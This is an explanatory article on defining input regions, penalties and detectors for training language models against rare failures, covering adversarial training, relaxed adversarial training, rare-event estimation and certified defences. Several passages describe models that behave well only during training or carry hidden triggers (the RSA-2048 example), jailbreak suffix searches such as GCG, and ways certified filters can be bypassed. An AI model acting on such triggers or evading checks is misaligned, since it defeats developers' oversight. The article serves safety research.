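# What counts as an input region when penalizing language model failures

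## Why penalize failures over a region and not only at known examples

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers shape those probabilities by training, partly to prevent failures, which are outputs the model should never produce, such as instructions for building a weapon or a password the operator wants kept secret. Developers usually address failures with an example-level penalty. They find an input that makes the model fail and add a term to the loss, the number that training reduces, to penalize the model for failing on that input.

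A penalty over a region also counts failures on inputs that nobody has written down. The developer chooses the region, which may be a set of inputs, a probability distribution over inputs or a set of the model's internal states, and penalizes either the worst failure in the region or the probability of failure across it. A region of internal states may include states that no input could produce, which is one way such a penalty can go wrong.

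### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model stores an embedding for each token, which is a vector of numbers learned during training (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2). The prompt becomes a sequence of vectors, one per token, that also include information about word order.

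A stack of layers then works on this row. Each layer computes an update for every position, partly from the vector at that position and partly from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the update to what was there before. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ on entering layer $l$, and $u_i^{(l)}$ is that layer's update, then

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + u_i^{(l)}.$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is a vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

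Tokens are discrete, while embeddings and activations are continuous, so a vector can lie halfway between "cat" and "dog" even though no token does. This matters for the choice of a region because a search among vectors can follow the slope of the loss smoothly towards a failure, but may end at a point that corresponds to no text. The number of possible inputs also matters, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{94}$ different prompts of only twenty tokens.

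### Adversarial training and the Redwood project

Adversarial training is the standard way to apply example-level penalties. An adversary, human or automatic, looks for an input on which the model fails. The developer trains the model on that input until the failure goes away, and the adversary then searches the updated model for another. Researchers developed much of the method on image classifiers, and most let the adversary make only small changes to an existing picture.

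In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) lifted that restriction. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and wanted a system that would never fail in one particular way, whatever text it received. They used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A generator fine-tuned on fan fiction took three sentences of a story and added one more, which was not supposed to introduce any physical injury to a character. They applied adversarial training only to a second language model, a classifier with 304 million parameters that scored each proposed sentence for injury. The system kept generating sentences until one scored low enough to pass. A failure was a sentence that introduced an injury but passed the classifier.

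The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 story snippets that contractors had labeled, then tested it with three kinds of attack. In the first, contractors wrote injurious snippets while checking the classifier's score, and could submit a snippet once its score fell below 0.05. OpenAI's GPT-3 then paraphrased these snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier still missed and contractors confirmed as injurious, along with harmless ones. Finally, contractors used a rewriting tool that highlighted the tokens to which the score was most sensitive. Clicking a token showed plausible replacements, ranked by how much each lowered the score. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

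The final classifier was harder to fool than the original. Contractors needed 26 minutes on average instead of 13 with the tool, and 44 instead of 20 without it. The miss rate on ordinary text stayed about the same. Among 100,033 fresh snippets, 2,447 of them injurious, each of the four classifiers missed two or three injurious ones, and the classifier trained without any attacks missed two. Misses were this rare largely because the team could set the passing score at about 0.2 percent with hardly any loss in the quality of the stories, though the filter then also rejected around a quarter of the harmless snippets. Snippets that fooled the final classifier fooled its predecessors nearly as often, which suggests that these weaknesses had been there from the start and that the training examples from earlier rounds had not covered them.

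Later in 2022, Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the work had fallen well short of its target and that the first announcement had been too positive. Using the tool, one team member took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, to which the classifier assigned a 0.10 percent probability of injury. The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning the telltale signs of the contractors' attacks and rating text as riskier only when those signs appeared. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

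This is weak evidence against adversarial training itself, and Redwood didn't claim a negative result. The contractors were told to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a remark hinting that somebody's throat was slit the day before, and the classifier saw few blatant ones. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final tool, and it was too small to fit the attack data even after training on it. A current model would presumably misunderstand far fewer descriptions of injuries. Ziegler and colleagues expected this improvement from larger models, but also expected the situation to stay qualitatively the same. Rare failures, at least, are still a problem in 2026. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues grant that alignment work has made harmful outputs much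 less likely, but still expect rare ones to occur in models that receive billions of queries a day.

### Why the search can come back empty while failures remain

Suppose a model fails on one input in a hundred million. A test on 100,000 random inputs, about the size of Redwood's, has about a one in a thousand chance of catching even one failure. But if the model handles a billion queries a day, it fails about ten times a day. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the failures that decide whether a system is safe to release are often too rare to appear even once in an evaluation set of practical size.

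An adversary does better than random sampling because it looks where failures seem likely, but its habits limit where it looks. Redwood's researchers found blatant failures with the same tool that contractors had used to find mostly borderline ones, partly because the researchers searched differently.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that once a model is in use, users may accidentally find failing inputs that nobody considered during training, and some will search for them with more resources than the developer used. Users often jailbreak a new model (get it to drop its safety training) soon after release. The essay also raises the possibility that a capable model might behave well only while it suspects that it is being trained. An adversary searching for failures during training would then find none, whether the model was safe or dangerous.

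In the hardest cases, the adversary knows exactly what would make the model fail but cannot produce it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) takes an example from Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves perfectly until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. This 617-digit number was set as a public challenge, and nobody had managed to factor it. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor the number to write the failing input. Adversarial training will therefore not construct this trigger (a feature of an input that makes the model fail), but somebody may well publish the factors one day.

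Redwood's paper had a similar example, which Filan quotes. The adversary can tell from the model's weights that the model will misbehave whenever SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, turns the input into a string that begins with 80 zero bits. Redwood thought such inputs were rare enough to defeat brute force and common enough to occur in a large deployment. That is doubtful, because only about one input in $10^{24}$ qualifies. At a billion queries a day, users would take trillions of years to hit one, and anyone who knows the rule can compute hashes far faster than users send prompts. RSA-2048 does not have this weakness, because someone with better mathematics or better machines than the developer could supply the factors.

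### Pseudo-inputs and relaxed adversarial training

In essays from 2018 and 2019, Christiano suggested two ways around the difficulty. The first lets the adversary describe a class of inputs, such as "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing a specific input. This description is called a pseudo-input. An overseer judges whether the model would fail on an input that fits it, and if so, training penalizes the model. The second lets the adversary control part of the model's internal computation, so that it can directly trigger whatever the factors would have triggered. Both need limits, because an adversary with enough freedom can make any model fail. For example, even a well-behaved model would fail on inputs described as "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone".

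Hubinger's essay gave the first suggestion a formal shape, under the name relaxed adversarial training. He treats a pseudo-input as a condition $\alpha$ that each input $x$ either meets or does not. Let $C(M,x)$ stand for the event that the model $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$, and let all probabilities refer to the inputs that the model will meet in use. Then he approximates the probability of failure by

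$$P\big(C(M,x)\big) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x)\big).$$

Hubinger's training penalty multiplies the chance that an input fitting a description turns up by the chance that the model fails when it does. Suppose one input in a million will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and the model fails on nine in ten of those. The penalty is then nine in ten million, and calculating it doesn't require factoring RSA-2048. Far-fetched descriptions add little to the penalty, so the developer has less need to rule them out one by one.

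For any single description, the product is the probability that an input both fits the description and makes the model fail. The maximum therefore cannot exceed the true probability of failure, and it falls far below it when failures are scattered over many unrelated triggers. The description "any input at all" would make the formula exact, but the second factor, the probability of failure given the description, would then be the quantity we wanted to estimate in the first place. So the method depends on estimating that factor for descriptions narrow enough to help. Hubinger recognized that this is difficult because the overseer cannot sample inputs that contain the factors, and has to work out from the model's internals what the model would do with them. He expected success to depend heavily on the quality of transparency tools, which are methods for examining a model's internal computation.

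In 2022, Adam Jermyn turned Christiano's other suggestion into latent adversarial training, a procedure for neural networks in which the adversary alters activations. For the RSA-2048 model, the adversary only needs to find the change in activations that the factors would cause.

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, studies the probabilities of failure instead. Its researchers treat a red team, the people or programs that try to make a model fail, as a random process that produces inputs. A red team that has never succeeded may still have a small chance of succeeding on its next attempt, and the researchers hope to estimate that chance from the structure of the network, without needing a failing input. They expect such estimates to serve as the relaxations that relaxed adversarial training requires. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu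 and Hilton, 2025) presents low probability estimation as an alternative to the standard adversarial training loop of finding a failing input and training on it. The method estimates the total probability of all failing inputs.

Between them, these proposals and the older work on adversarial examples offer five kinds of region over which a developer can penalize failure:

- Token edits give the set of prompts that one can reach from a known prompt by replacing, inserting or deleting a few tokens.
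- A ball around token embeddings contains every vector within a fixed distance of a known prompt's embeddings, whether or not any text corresponds to it.
- A set of prompts with the same meaning contains the rewordings of a known prompt, however little their tokens have in common.
- An input distribution assigns a probability to every prompt, so that one can ask how likely the model is to fail on a random draw, as in Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*.
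- A region of hidden activations contains internal states of the model, usually those that an adversary can reach by changing real activations within some limit.

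## Stating the failure, the region and the penalty

A developer who wants to penalize failure has to decide what counts as a failure, where to look for it, and how to turn the result into a number that training can reduce. Let $M$ be the model and $M(x)$ its output on a prompt $x$. A failure detector $C$ marks each output as a failure, $C(M(x))=1$, or as harmless, $C(M(x))=0$. The region is either a set $R$ of inputs or internal states, or a probability distribution $D$ over inputs. $D$ is the base distribution, and the model's probability of failing under it is

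$$p=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big].$$

Low probability estimation aims to estimate this $p$. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the model always picks its top-scoring token. A model that picks tokens at random may fail on one run and succeed on the next with the same input, so $p$ also depends on those random choices.

Whether an output is a failure can depend on the input. In Redwood's project, a low injury score was correct for one snippet and a failure for another, so the detector needs both $x$ and $M(x)$. If the region consists of hidden activations, the later layers compute an output from the altered activation, and $C$ evaluates that output as usual.

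### Three penalties

The detector jumps from 0 to 1, so training has no slope to follow. Developers therefore train on a smooth loss $\ell(M,x)$ that rises as failure becomes more likely, such as the probability that the model assigns to a secret password. They add this penalty to the loss for ordinary useful work, because otherwise a model that refused every request would score perfectly.

If somebody has found failing inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the example-level penalty is the average loss on them:

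$$L_{\text{example}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell(M,x_i).$$

A failure on any other input adds nothing to this sum. The developer has to hope that the model generalizes from the listed failures to the rest, and in Redwood's project it did so only partly.

The worst-case penalty is the highest loss anywhere in the region:

$$L_{\text{worst}}=\max_{x\in R}\ell(M,x).$$

Developers often give each training prompt its own small region and average the maxima. Training doesn't penalize failures outside these regions. It also misses some failures inside them, because nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses the worst point a search has found. The maximum also doesn't measure how common failures are, so a model that fails at a single point in $R$ can get the same penalty as one that fails at half the points.

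The probability penalty is an estimate of $p$, which training lowers. It weights failures only by how often they occur under $D$. If one failure is a million times rarer than another, its penalty is a million times smaller, and a small gain in usefulness can outweigh it. A failure on an input to which $D$ assigns zero probability adds nothing to the penalty.

For a finite set of prompts, each with positive probability under $D$, the true $p$ is zero exactly when no prompt in the set makes the model fail. The same models therefore count as perfect under the worst-case and probability penalties, but the two penalties rank imperfect models differently.

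### Penalizing the worst one percent

Some penalties lie between the average and the maximum. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, studied image classifiers and asked them to withstand most small changes to a picture instead of all of them. One way to write this is to set aside the worst fraction $\rho$ of changes, say one percent, and penalize the highest loss among the rest. Whatever happens in that one percent then goes unpunished. Because this quantity is hard to train on, they used the mean loss over the worst fraction, which is never smaller. In finance it is known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

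$$\text{CVaR}=\min_{a}\Big\{a+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-a,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The number $a$ settles at the cutoff for the worst fraction of losses. In training, the program draws random changes to each picture, adjusts $a$, and then updates the classifier using only the losses above $a$.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed each color value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The figures below are percentages of test images.

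| Training | Correct on unchanged images | Correct under at least 99% of random changes | Correct under a deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Worst-case penalty | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Mean loss over the worst fraction | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

With the intermediate penalty, the classifier kept nearly all its accuracy on unchanged images and did best against random changes, but an attack within the same limits still fooled it on more than 99 percent of images. The failures took up a tiny share of the region around most images, but an attacker could find them directly. Training on the worst case made the classifier far more accurate under attack but lowered its accuracy on unchanged images by ten percentage points.

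The intermediate penalty does little about very rare failures when the loss is always 0 or 1. If $p$ is smaller than $\rho$, the worst fraction contains every failure, and its mean loss is $p/\rho$. Penalizing the worst one percent is then the same as multiplying the probability penalty by 100, which does not make failures any easier to find.

Researchers have since applied the same measure to language models. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J to continue film reviews positively and online comments without abuse. They trained on whole batches at first, then on only the worst-scoring share of each. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that lets the user choose this share after training, and tested the method on models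 of up to 8 billion parameters. They object to limits on average harm because very safe responses can offset harmful ones.

The objective that Liu and colleagues use takes the worst fraction of the model's possible responses to each prompt and averages the result over a dataset of prompts. This suits a model that occasionally gives a terrible answer to an ordinary question. Shrinking the fraction will not help if the danger is a trigger that no prompt in the dataset contains.

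### Coverage, estimability and feasibility

Whichever penalty a developer uses, the region itself can be a poor choice. Three tests help to judge it:

- Coverage: does every failure that matters correspond to some point in the region?
- Estimability: can the developer find a failure in the region, or measure how likely one is, within the available budget?
- Feasibility: can a useful model avoid failing everywhere in the region?

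Estimability and feasibility come from two conditions that *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* attributes to Christiano. For estimability, he wanted the adversary to be able to find a pseudo-input easily on which the model behaves unacceptably, if there is one. That condition applies to a worst-case penalty. The counterpart for a probability penalty is that $p$ can be estimated with a practical amount of compute. For feasibility, he wanted it to remain "easy enough" for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.

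The essay comes close to stating a coverage requirement. If a model is too likely to fail in use, the essay's method would need some description of inputs that would convince the overseer of this. This requirement matters more for token edits and embedding balls, which exclude most possible inputs from the start.

Widening a region tends to improve coverage but make feasibility harder to achieve. Suppose an operator gives a model a password to keep secret, and the detector reports a failure whenever the password appears in an output. The developer might begin with a region made up of rewordings of "What is the password?" A useful model can refuse all of these. But the region leaves out a request to translate the model's instructions into French, and the translation would include the password.

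Extending the region to everything a user could type solves that problem. But the region then includes cases where a user who already knows the password pastes in a sentence containing it and asks for help with the grammar. A model that corrects the sentence properly reveals nothing, but the detector marks a failure. To avoid the penalty, the model would have to garble the user's text.

The developer could go further and include every vector the network's last step could receive. If a model can write the password at all, some of those vectors will make it do so. No useful model could pass, and a worst-case penalty would push training towards over-conservatism, where the model loses useful behavior because it was penalized for harmless or impossible cases.

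A simple fix for the grammar problem is to change the detector so that it ignores a password the user has already typed. Feasibility therefore depends on both the detector and the region, so a developer who finds a wide region infeasible should check the definition of failure before shrinking the region.

Alignment Research Center suggests adding noise to the training distribution so that it covers more inputs. In the limit, this gives the uniform distribution, which includes every failing input, if there are any. But each failing input then has a tiny probability, and most of the failures the distribution includes may look nothing like those users would meet.

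### What random sampling can establish

The simplest way to measure failure is to draw prompts from $D$ and run the model. Suppose a tester draws $n$ prompts independently and sees no failure. If the true probability is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The tester can therefore state, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability of failure is below about $3/n$. A clean test on 100,000 prompts gives a bound of 3 in 100,000. For a model that answers a billion queries a day, this still allows up to 30,000 expected failures a day. To lower the bound to one expected failure a day, the tester would need three billion clean samples, or three days of traffic.

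The true probability may be far below the bound, but the sample cannot show how far. Wu and Hilton point out that a tester who almost always sees zero failures cannot tell a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* approaches the same problem from the other side and asks how likely a model is to fail at some point in use if it never failed in training. The calculation begins by treating every rate of acceptable behavior between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ comes to

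$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

After 100,000 trials without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next billion queries is 99.99 percent. This calculation starts from a harsh assumption, that a model that fails half the time is as likely as a nearly perfect one before any testing. Under that assumption, the developer would need about 99 times as many tests as later uses, all without a failure, to lower the chance to one percent.

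Both calculations also require the tested prompts and the later ones to come from the same distribution. This is hard to guarantee if a model is looking for differences between them. In the essay's example, a deceptive model could use the date to behave well on text from the training period and badly on anything later.

### A trigger of three tokens

In a hypothetical case, a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and receives prompts of exactly 20 tokens. It fails if and only if the prompt contains one particular sequence of three consecutive tokens, which the developer doesn't know.

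Let $D$ choose every token uniformly at random. The three tokens can begin at any of 18 positions, and at each position they match with probability $1/50{,}000^3$. Prompts that contain the sequence twice are too rare to matter, so

$$p\approx\frac{18}{50{,}000^3}\approx1.4\times10^{-13}.$$

On average, a tester needs about $7\times10^{12}$ random prompts to hit the trigger once, which takes 19 years at a billion prompts a day. About $10^{81}$ prompts cause the failure, but some $10^{94}$ prompts are possible.

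The set of all 20-token prompts has perfect coverage here. It is presumably also feasible, because a useful model can learn to treat the sequence like any other text. The obstacle is estimability, at least with random sampling.

An example-level penalty has no effect until someone finds the trigger sequence. The exact worst-case penalty would be at its maximum, but a search would detect this only by finding the trigger. The exact probability penalty would be $1.4\times10^{-13}$, and the mean over the worst one percent would be $1.4\times10^{-11}$. Both are negligible beside an ordinary training loss unless the developer rescales them.

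Better estimators than random sampling exist, but researchers have tested them only on events much more likely than this trigger. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) worked with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, as Wu and Hilton had done. The three-token trigger is about 7,000 times rarer than the lower end of that range. Parulekar and Liu also argue that the direction of an error matters, since an underestimate can hide a real failure while an overestimate can waste auditors' time on false alarms.

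As with the SHA-256 rule, the low probability offers no protection once someone knows the sequence.

### When the failure detector is wrong

So far we have assumed a perfect detector. A password detector can be nearly perfect, because a program can search the output for an exact string, though it will miss a password spelled backwards. Detecting most failures takes judgment, so Wu and Hilton suggest using another language model as the detector. For example, to test whether a model writes buggy code, we could show the code to OpenAI's GPT-4, ask whether it contains bugs, and count a final "YES" as a failure.

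For catastrophic actions, Alignment Research Center would start with a weaker model that the developer trusts. This model could take longer over each action, question the stronger model about it, run experiments to check the answers and flag anything it did not understand. The researchers want a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that a useful model will almost never set off. They say they do not yet know how to build one.

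Both kinds of error carry over into the penalty. Suppose the detector catches a share $s$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless outputs. If $p$ is the true probability of failure, the measured probability is

$$sp+f(1-p).$$

Suppose the true probability of failure is one in a hundred million, and a detector catches 90 percent of failures but also flags one harmless output in a million. The measured probability is then about $1.009\times10^{-6}$. Removing every real failure would lower it by less than one percent, so a probability penalty would mostly train the model to avoid false alarms. For the three-token trigger, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about $10^{-13}$ for real failures to make up most of the measured probability. A worst-case penalty is even more sensitive to false alarms, because a single one anywhere in the region can be the maximum.

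Missed failures do less damage if the detector has at least a small chance of catching each kind. The Alignment Research Center imagines an AI system that guards a diamond, and a thief who tampers with the sensors so well that the detector catches him only once in a trillion attempts. A developer who could estimate and reduce the probability of a detected theft might still make the vault safer. But one in a trillion is a thousand times smaller than the smallest probability on which Wu and Hilton tested their estimators. And if the detector has no chance of recognizing some kind of catastrophe, and the model has learned this, the model can cause that catastrophe without raising any of the three penalties. Changing the input region would not help, because the detector would miss the same output whichever input produced it.

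An operator with a reliable detector that takes little compute could run it on every output and block the failures. The Alignment Research Center assumes that a catastrophe detector would take too much compute for this, and adds that blocking an action can be disastrous when there is no safe alternative.

False alarms are a particular problem in wide regions, where strange inputs are likely to produce strange outputs. For a distribution broad enough to include any input the model might receive in use, Wu and Hilton would define catastrophe so strictly that a model could not cause one by accident. A detector that strict will miss lesser failures, such as a leaked password, so the developer will need a separate detector for those.

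## Regions made of token edits around known prompts

The simplest region contains every prompt within a few token edits (substitutions, insertions or deletions) of a known one. The edit distance between two prompts is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, and the region's radius $r$ is the largest distance allowed from the known prompt. Work on jailbreaks often allows only adding a suffix, a string of tokens at the end of the prompt.

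### How many prompts a few edits reach

The table below counts the prompts that three edits can produce from a prompt of $n=20$ tokens, with a vocabulary of $V=50{,}000$. Replacing each 3 in the formulas with $k$ gives the counts for $k$ edits. The last column is for the earlier hypothetical model that fails whenever three particular tokens appear in a row. The clean prompt contains none of those tokens, and the model now accepts prompts of any length.

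| Change | Formula | Prompts reached | Prompts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three substitutions | $\binom{n}{3}(V-1)^3$ | $1.4\times10^{17}$ | 18 |
| Three deletions | at most $\binom{n}{3}$ | at most 1,140 | 0 |
| Suffix of three tokens | $V^3$ | $1.25\times10^{14}$ | 1 |
| Three insertions in one block | at most $(n+1)V^3$ | at most $2.6\times10^{15}$ | 21 |
| Three insertions anywhere | at most $\binom{n+3}{3}V^3$ | at most $2.2\times10^{17}$ | 21 |

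Allowing two substitutions would give a region of about $4.8\times10^{11}$ prompts, none of which would fail, because the trigger needs three tokens that the clean prompt lacks. A penalty over that region would therefore miss the trigger. Allowing a third substitution adds 18 failing prompts, one for each position where the trigger sequence can start.

A random member of the three-substitution set is one of those 18 failures with probability $1.3\times10^{-16}$. This is 1,140 times lower than the failure probability for a prompt drawn uniformly from all 20-token prompts, mainly because three randomly chosen positions are rarely next to each other. Staying close to a known prompt therefore doesn't make failures easier to sample. Allowing a long suffix doesn't even keep prompts close to the known one. With 20 free tokens at the end, the region has about $10^{94}$ members, as many as there are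 20-token prompts.

Developers can shrink a region by limiting the replacements for each word, but the combinations still multiply. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed at most eight similar words as replacements for each word of a film review. The median review had $10^{31}$ versions.

### Enclosing every substitution in a box

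Interval bound propagation covers such a set without listing it. Every allowed replacement for a word has an embedding. For each coordinate, the program records the smallest and largest value among these embeddings, which gives a box that contains all of them. It then works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each activation could take. If a unit computes $\sum_j a_j z_j + b$, and each $z_j$ lies between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, its highest possible value is

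$$\sum_{a_j>0} a_j u_j+\sum_{a_j<0} a_j \ell_j+b.$$

The program ends with an upper bound on the loss over every allowed text. If the correct class still scores highest under the least favorable bounds, no combination of allowed replacements can change the classifier's answer, and the program has certified the classifier on that text.

But the box also contains vectors that are not the embedding of any word. Suppose a word has the embedding $(1,2)$ and its only replacement has $(2,1)$. The coordinates add up to 3 in both cases, but the box includes $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, so the bounds on the sum run from 2 to 4. Later layers can loosen the bounds further.

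For training, Jia and colleagues added the upper bound to the ordinary loss. Any error in this worst-case penalty is an overestimate, whereas a penalty based on a search errs by underestimating. Their best classifier, a small convolutional network, was certifiably correct on 74.2 percent of test reviews. A search for harmful substitutions left it correct on 75.0 percent, so its true worst-case accuracy was between those two figures. Training on random substitutions instead left 35.2 percent correct under the same search and only 0.3 percent certifiably correct.

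Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowed up to three typing errors in a sentence from a film review, each replacing a character with a neighboring one on the keyboard. This gave at most 1.4 million versions of a sentence, few enough to check exhaustively. They started bound propagation from a tighter shape than a box, because a box would also have included sentences with every character changed at once.

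| Training | Correct on unchanged text | Correct under a search for bad typos | Correct on every allowed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Typos found by the search | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Training on the typos that the search found made the classifier resist that search, but about two thirds of the apparent successes disappeared when the researchers tried every version. One remaining failure came from changing "seen" to "sern". With synonyms, where a sentence had at most 5,136 versions, search-based training reached 74.6 percent under the exhaustive check, close to the 76.5 percent reached by training with interval bounds. A decent search may therefore be enough when the region is tiny.

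These networks had only a few layers, and the bounds loosen with depth. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found them too loose to use on BERT, a language model from 2018. Tighter methods have since been applied to larger models, though none near the scale of a current chatbot. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes bounds for BERT-tiny and models of GPT-2's size, and certifies claims about how their components work. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves properties over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, but only after replacing part of a GPT-2-scale model with a symbolic program. It does not verify unmodified GPT-2.

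### Voting over shortened prompts

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so its depth matters less. The method runs a classifier on many randomly damaged copies of a text and returns the most common answer. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, led by a different Huang, damage the text by deleting each token with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.

Suppose an attacker substitutes $r$ tokens. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, the deletions remove all of them, and what remains is the same as if the attacker had done nothing. The attack can therefore shift the share of votes for any answer by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. If the leading answer has share $\mu_1$ and the runner-up $\mu_2$, the result is safe from any attack of up to

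$$r=\left\lfloor \log_{p_{\text{del}}}\!\left(1-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}\right)\right\rfloor$$

edits. The same radius holds when the attacker mixes substitutions with insertions and deletions, since deleting tokens can reduce both texts to the same shorter one. The program estimates the shares by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95 percent.

Even a unanimous vote certifies $r$ edits only if $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ is at least one half. At a deletion rate of 90 percent, the limit is six edits. To certify a 20-token prompt against the three-token trigger, the rate would have to be at least 79 percent, which leaves about four tokens. Nobody would need to know the trigger, but few 20-token prompts still make sense with four tokens left.

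Longer inputs can do without more of their tokens. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a malware detector that reads programs as strings of bytes. The detector was certifiably correct on 91 percent of programs for up to 128 edited bytes, using on the order of a thousand runs of the model per program. Trying every edited version would have taken more than $10^{308}$ runs.

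For ordinary text the radii are much smaller. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on five datasets. On satirical news articles, which averaged 385 words, the median certificate covered eight edited words, or at least $10^{54}$ texts, and accuracy on unedited articles fell only from 94.2 to 92.1 percent. On film reviews the median was two words, and accuracy fell from 93.5 to 88.3 percent. A single adjective can decide whether a review is positive, so the classifier loses accuracy when the deletions remove such words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the deletion rate to the length of the text, which made the median certified region up to $10^{30}$ times larger. Both papers certified text classifiers, not models that write answers.

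*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, which protects a filter that screens prompts for harmful requests. It removes up to $d$ tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs the filter on each shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appends at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one shortened version is the original request, so erase-and-check rejects the prompt whenever the filter would have flagged that request on its own.

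For a suffix of 20 tokens, 21 checks cover about $10^{94}$ prompts. The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on the original requests, which was 92 percent with Llama 2 as the filter and 100 percent with a small classifier trained for the task. With these filters, the procedure accepted 97 and 98 percent of harmless prompts, respectively. Tokens scattered through the prompt take far more computation to handle, because the number of versions to check grows roughly as $n^d$ for $d$ scattered tokens in a prompt of $n$ tokens. With the small classifier, checking took 0.3 seconds for two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for six.

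The guarantee holds only if the attacker leaves the original request intact, because erasing cannot restore a word that he has replaced. It also doesn't cover a trigger attached to a harmless request. Every shortened version would look harmless, so the filter would accept the prompt and the model would fail.

### Certificates for large models in 2025 and 2026

Recent certificates for large models mostly concern a detector's yes-or-no answer. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to detect harmful requests and smoothed it by randomly replacing tokens in the prompt. They certified its answers against an average of 2.02 substituted tokens. With Llama-3-8B as the detector and all changes confined to a suffix, the average was 6.41. The method only needs the detector's answers, so it should also apply to newer models, though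 the number of substitutions it can certify will depend on how well they classify prompts with randomly replaced tokens.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) fine-tunes the model on damaged prompts so that it performs better on them. The method leaves the structural parts of a prompt unchanged and samples from the tokens that carry the meaning. The number of tokens to keep is again a compromise, and always keeping all of them gives no certificate.

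Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses are jailbroken. Its original guarantee, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out, assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working once some number $k$ of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes instead that the changed suffix can still succeed with a small probability. This is more believable, but it requires estimating that probability for attacks that do not exist yet. According to *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), guarantees of this family, including erase-and-check, require the adversarial content to be local and limited in size, so they may not cover a harmful request that has been reworded.

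### Searching for suffixes

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) automatically searches for suffixes that make a model comply with harmful requests. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the token embeddings to pick promising replacements, tries a batch of single-token changes, keeps the best and repeats. *HarmBench* (2024) used GCG in a training method called R2D2. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 500 steps with a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. At each step, they improved eight of these prompts with five rounds of GCG and trained the model on the results.

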